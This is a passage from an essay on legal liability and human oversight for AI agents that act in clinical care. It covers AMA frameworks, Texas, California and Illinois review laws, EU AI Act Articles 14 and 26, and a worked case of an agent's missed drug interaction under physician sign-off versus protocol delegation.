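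The phrase "at the direction of the treating physician" is easy to apply when a physician types a request, but harder when an agent works through test results overnight under the hospital's permissions. A protocol that the treating physician has approved might count as direction, but one that a committee wrote before the patient joined the practice probably shouldn't.

In October, the AMA published a framework for agents that perform clinical functions, based on the principle that an agent must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that its four organising questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce adds that the AMA intends the questions to guide decisions on liability and licensing. The framework has no legal force,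 but a hospital committee could ask the same questions about each task separately, because an agent might have good evidence for renewing statins and none for changing insulin doses.

Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that the AMA followed at the end of October with a framework for how different parties should share responsibility for AI's decisions, actions and failures. The AMA's earlier policy was that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability when the system itself fails or misdiagnoses. The AMA's *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component* describes one company that agreed, IDx, which made the first AI that the FDA cleared to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review. Its founder, the physician Michael Abramoff, called liability "essential".

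IDx could accept that risk more easily than an agent's developer could. Its product answers one question from one kind of image, so the company can estimate the product's error rate. A general agent's error rate depends on the task, the record and the permissions each hospital chooses.

AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) keeps physicians responsible for clinical judgment, while the AMA has asked the federal government to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. These positions are compatible if each party is liable for what it controls. A physician would be liable for prescribing a statin to the wrong patient if the facts were on the screen, and the developer would be liable if its software had hidden them. Patients could reasonably object if physicians kept the final say over every action but carried no liability for any AI error.

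### State laws that require review

According to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026), US states regulate AI in patient care through a patchwork of laws. Most of these laws cover AI in general and don't mention health care, but a few address review by a clinician.

| Law | What it requires | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 (2025) | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations must review the records it creates and tell patients about its use | A physician can't leave an agent's notes unread |
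| California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024) | AI-written messages about a patient's health must carry a notice, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them | An unreviewed reply needs the notice; a reviewed draft doesn't |
| Illinois House Bill 1806 (2025) | AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own in mental health care; a licensed professional must review and approve them | An agent can't change a therapy plan alone |

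Other laws apply to insurers. Texas Senate Bill 815 (2025) prohibits utilization review agents, the people or firms that judge for insurers whether care is necessary, from using an automated decision system to decide against a patient. So if a hospital's AI agent sends a request to an insurer's software, that software is not allowed to make the decision to refuse it. The AMA's new policies also call for physicians to review AI coverage decisions (Pierce, 2026, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*).

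Laws that call for review do little to define it. In California, a physician who glances at an AI draft for five seconds may be exempt from the notice requirement, but the patient is arguably worse off than if the message had gone out unreviewed with a warning. Utah's draft bill is better on this point because it does not count review by people who are too rushed or poorly informed to judge the output.

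Federal anti-discrimination rules also require physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA, which opposed the proposal. One physician is unlikely to notice a pattern of discrimination, so in practice the health system has to do that analysis.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

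An agent that recommends treatment would usually be a medical device in the EU. If it also needs an outside body's assessment under the device rules, as most such software does, the AI Act treats it as high-risk. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

The Act's original text applied these duties to emergency triage from August 2, 2026, and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. A hospital that buys an agent now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect, so it should ask for these controls in the contract.

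Articles 14 and 26 are fairer to clinicians than a rule that only requires review, because they require the developer to make oversight possible and the hospital to support it. They don't require a clinician to approve each action. An agent under bounded delegation could comply if trained staff could understand its work and stop it in time.

### One wrong renewal, supervised in two ways

Suppose a 68-year-old man has taken simvastatin, a statin, for years. A dermatologist at another clinic prescribes a 12-week course of itraconazole, an antifungal, for a toenail infection. Physicians should not combine the two, because itraconazole can raise simvastatin to levels that break down muscle and damage the kidneys. The dermatologist's letter is in the man's record as a scan, but the agent that handles his next statin renewal doesn't open any scans. Its summary reads, "No interacting medicines found."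 Two weeks later he is in hospital with kidney failure.

In one version, the agent prepared the renewal and a physician signed it. In the other, a clinic protocol let the agent renew statins for stable patients, and the renewal went to the pharmacy without anyone seeing it first.

The man could sue for negligence. He would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful professional or organisation, and so caused his injury. He could also bring a product-liability claim, which concerns defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings.

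| | Physician signed | Agent acted under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Would a careful physician have opened the letter, given what the screen showed? | Did a physician know about the antifungal, or ignore an escalation? |
| Health system | Did it give the physician enough time, training and information? | Was it reasonable to delegate renewals, and did it test and monitor the agent? |
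| Developer | Could a safer design have read the scan, or shown that nobody had? Did the developer warn the clinic? | The same questions, and was the product safe enough to act without a physician's check? |

If a physician signed the order, the most familiar claim is against that physician. Experts would testify about what a careful physician does before renewing a statin. The log might show that the physician spent 12 seconds on the order. If the screen showed "Scanned letters not searched", the physician's defense would be weak. If it showed only that the agent had found no interacting medicines, much of the blame would shift to whoever designed the screen. In either case, an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence as well as its own.

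Under the protocol, no physician made a decision about this patient that day, so the claim would focus on the health system and the people who approved the protocol. A court might ask whether they had tested the agent on patients with outside prescriptions. An expert interviewed by Penn LDI calls local validation "nonnegotiable" because good results reported by a vendor don't guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients. If the clinic had skipped local validation, the man's lawyers could cite such advice to argue that the clinic fell below a reasonable standard.

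The developer's legal position changes too. In many states, the maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their physician (the learned intermediary doctrine). That defence fits the case where a physician signs the order. It looks much weaker when the developer sold the agent to work without a physician checking each case, although the developer could argue that it had warned the physicians who wrote the protocol.

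US courts also disagree about whether software is a "product". In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot go ahead, but that case didn't involve medical care. The EU's new product-liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

FDA clearance might not protect the developer from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a device that the FDA had cleared because it resembled an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most state-law claims over a device that had passed the FDA's much stricter full approval process.

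A hospital that builds its own agent may fall into two of the table's rows. If its staff wrote the instruction to skip scanned documents, the hospital helped create the design fault. The model's maker, the EHR company and the hospital might then blame one another. Their contracts can determine which of them ultimately pays, but usually can't take away the patient's right to sue.

Courts have not yet decided the most important questions here, including whether a physician is negligent for missing an omission that the screen concealed, whether the author of a protocol is responsible for each action an agent takes under it, and whether an agent's order is a product or a medical service. Until courts rule, health systems and insurers can only reason from older cases about devices, employees and hospital policies.

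### Is it fair to hold the signer liable?

Many clinicians object that a signature makes them liable for work they could not realistically have checked. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

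The arithmetic supports the objection. In the sample morning described earlier, the physician had 27 minutes for nine orders. If each order depended on 27 tool calls and the physician spent ten seconds reviewing each call, reviewing the calls alone would take about 40 minutes. The physician would have to sign without a full check or leave some patients waiting for their medicine.

The objection doesn't cover everything, though. Checking the drug, the dose and the listed allergies takes seconds, and a physician who skips that has no good excuse. Physicians can also refuse to sign. If a signature carried no liability, hospitals could treat it as a formality and clinicians would have less reason to read the order.

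Negligence law can take much of this into account, because it requires reasonable care, not perfection. A signature is evidence that the physician accepted the order, but it doesn't prove they were careless. In practice, though, a jury that sees a scanned letter enlarged on a courtroom screen may find it hard to believe that a careful physician could have missed it among hundreds of documents. Even a physician who wins may spend years defending the case.

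A fairer rule would hold clinicians who sign orders liable only for what the screen showed them and they had time to check. The developer would be liable for misleading displays, and the health system for the workload. If a health system can pass liability to its physicians, it may require them to sign every order without giving them time to read each one. The fairer rule would remove that incentive. It would be safer to let the agent do a few well-tested tasks without sign-off and have physicians review the rest properly.

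A court would need to know what the physician saw in order to apply such a rule. Health systems should therefore save the approval screen as it appeared when the physician signed, along with the agent's log and the number of items waiting in the queue. Those records could show that the physician was careless, or that nobody could have done the job in the time allowed.
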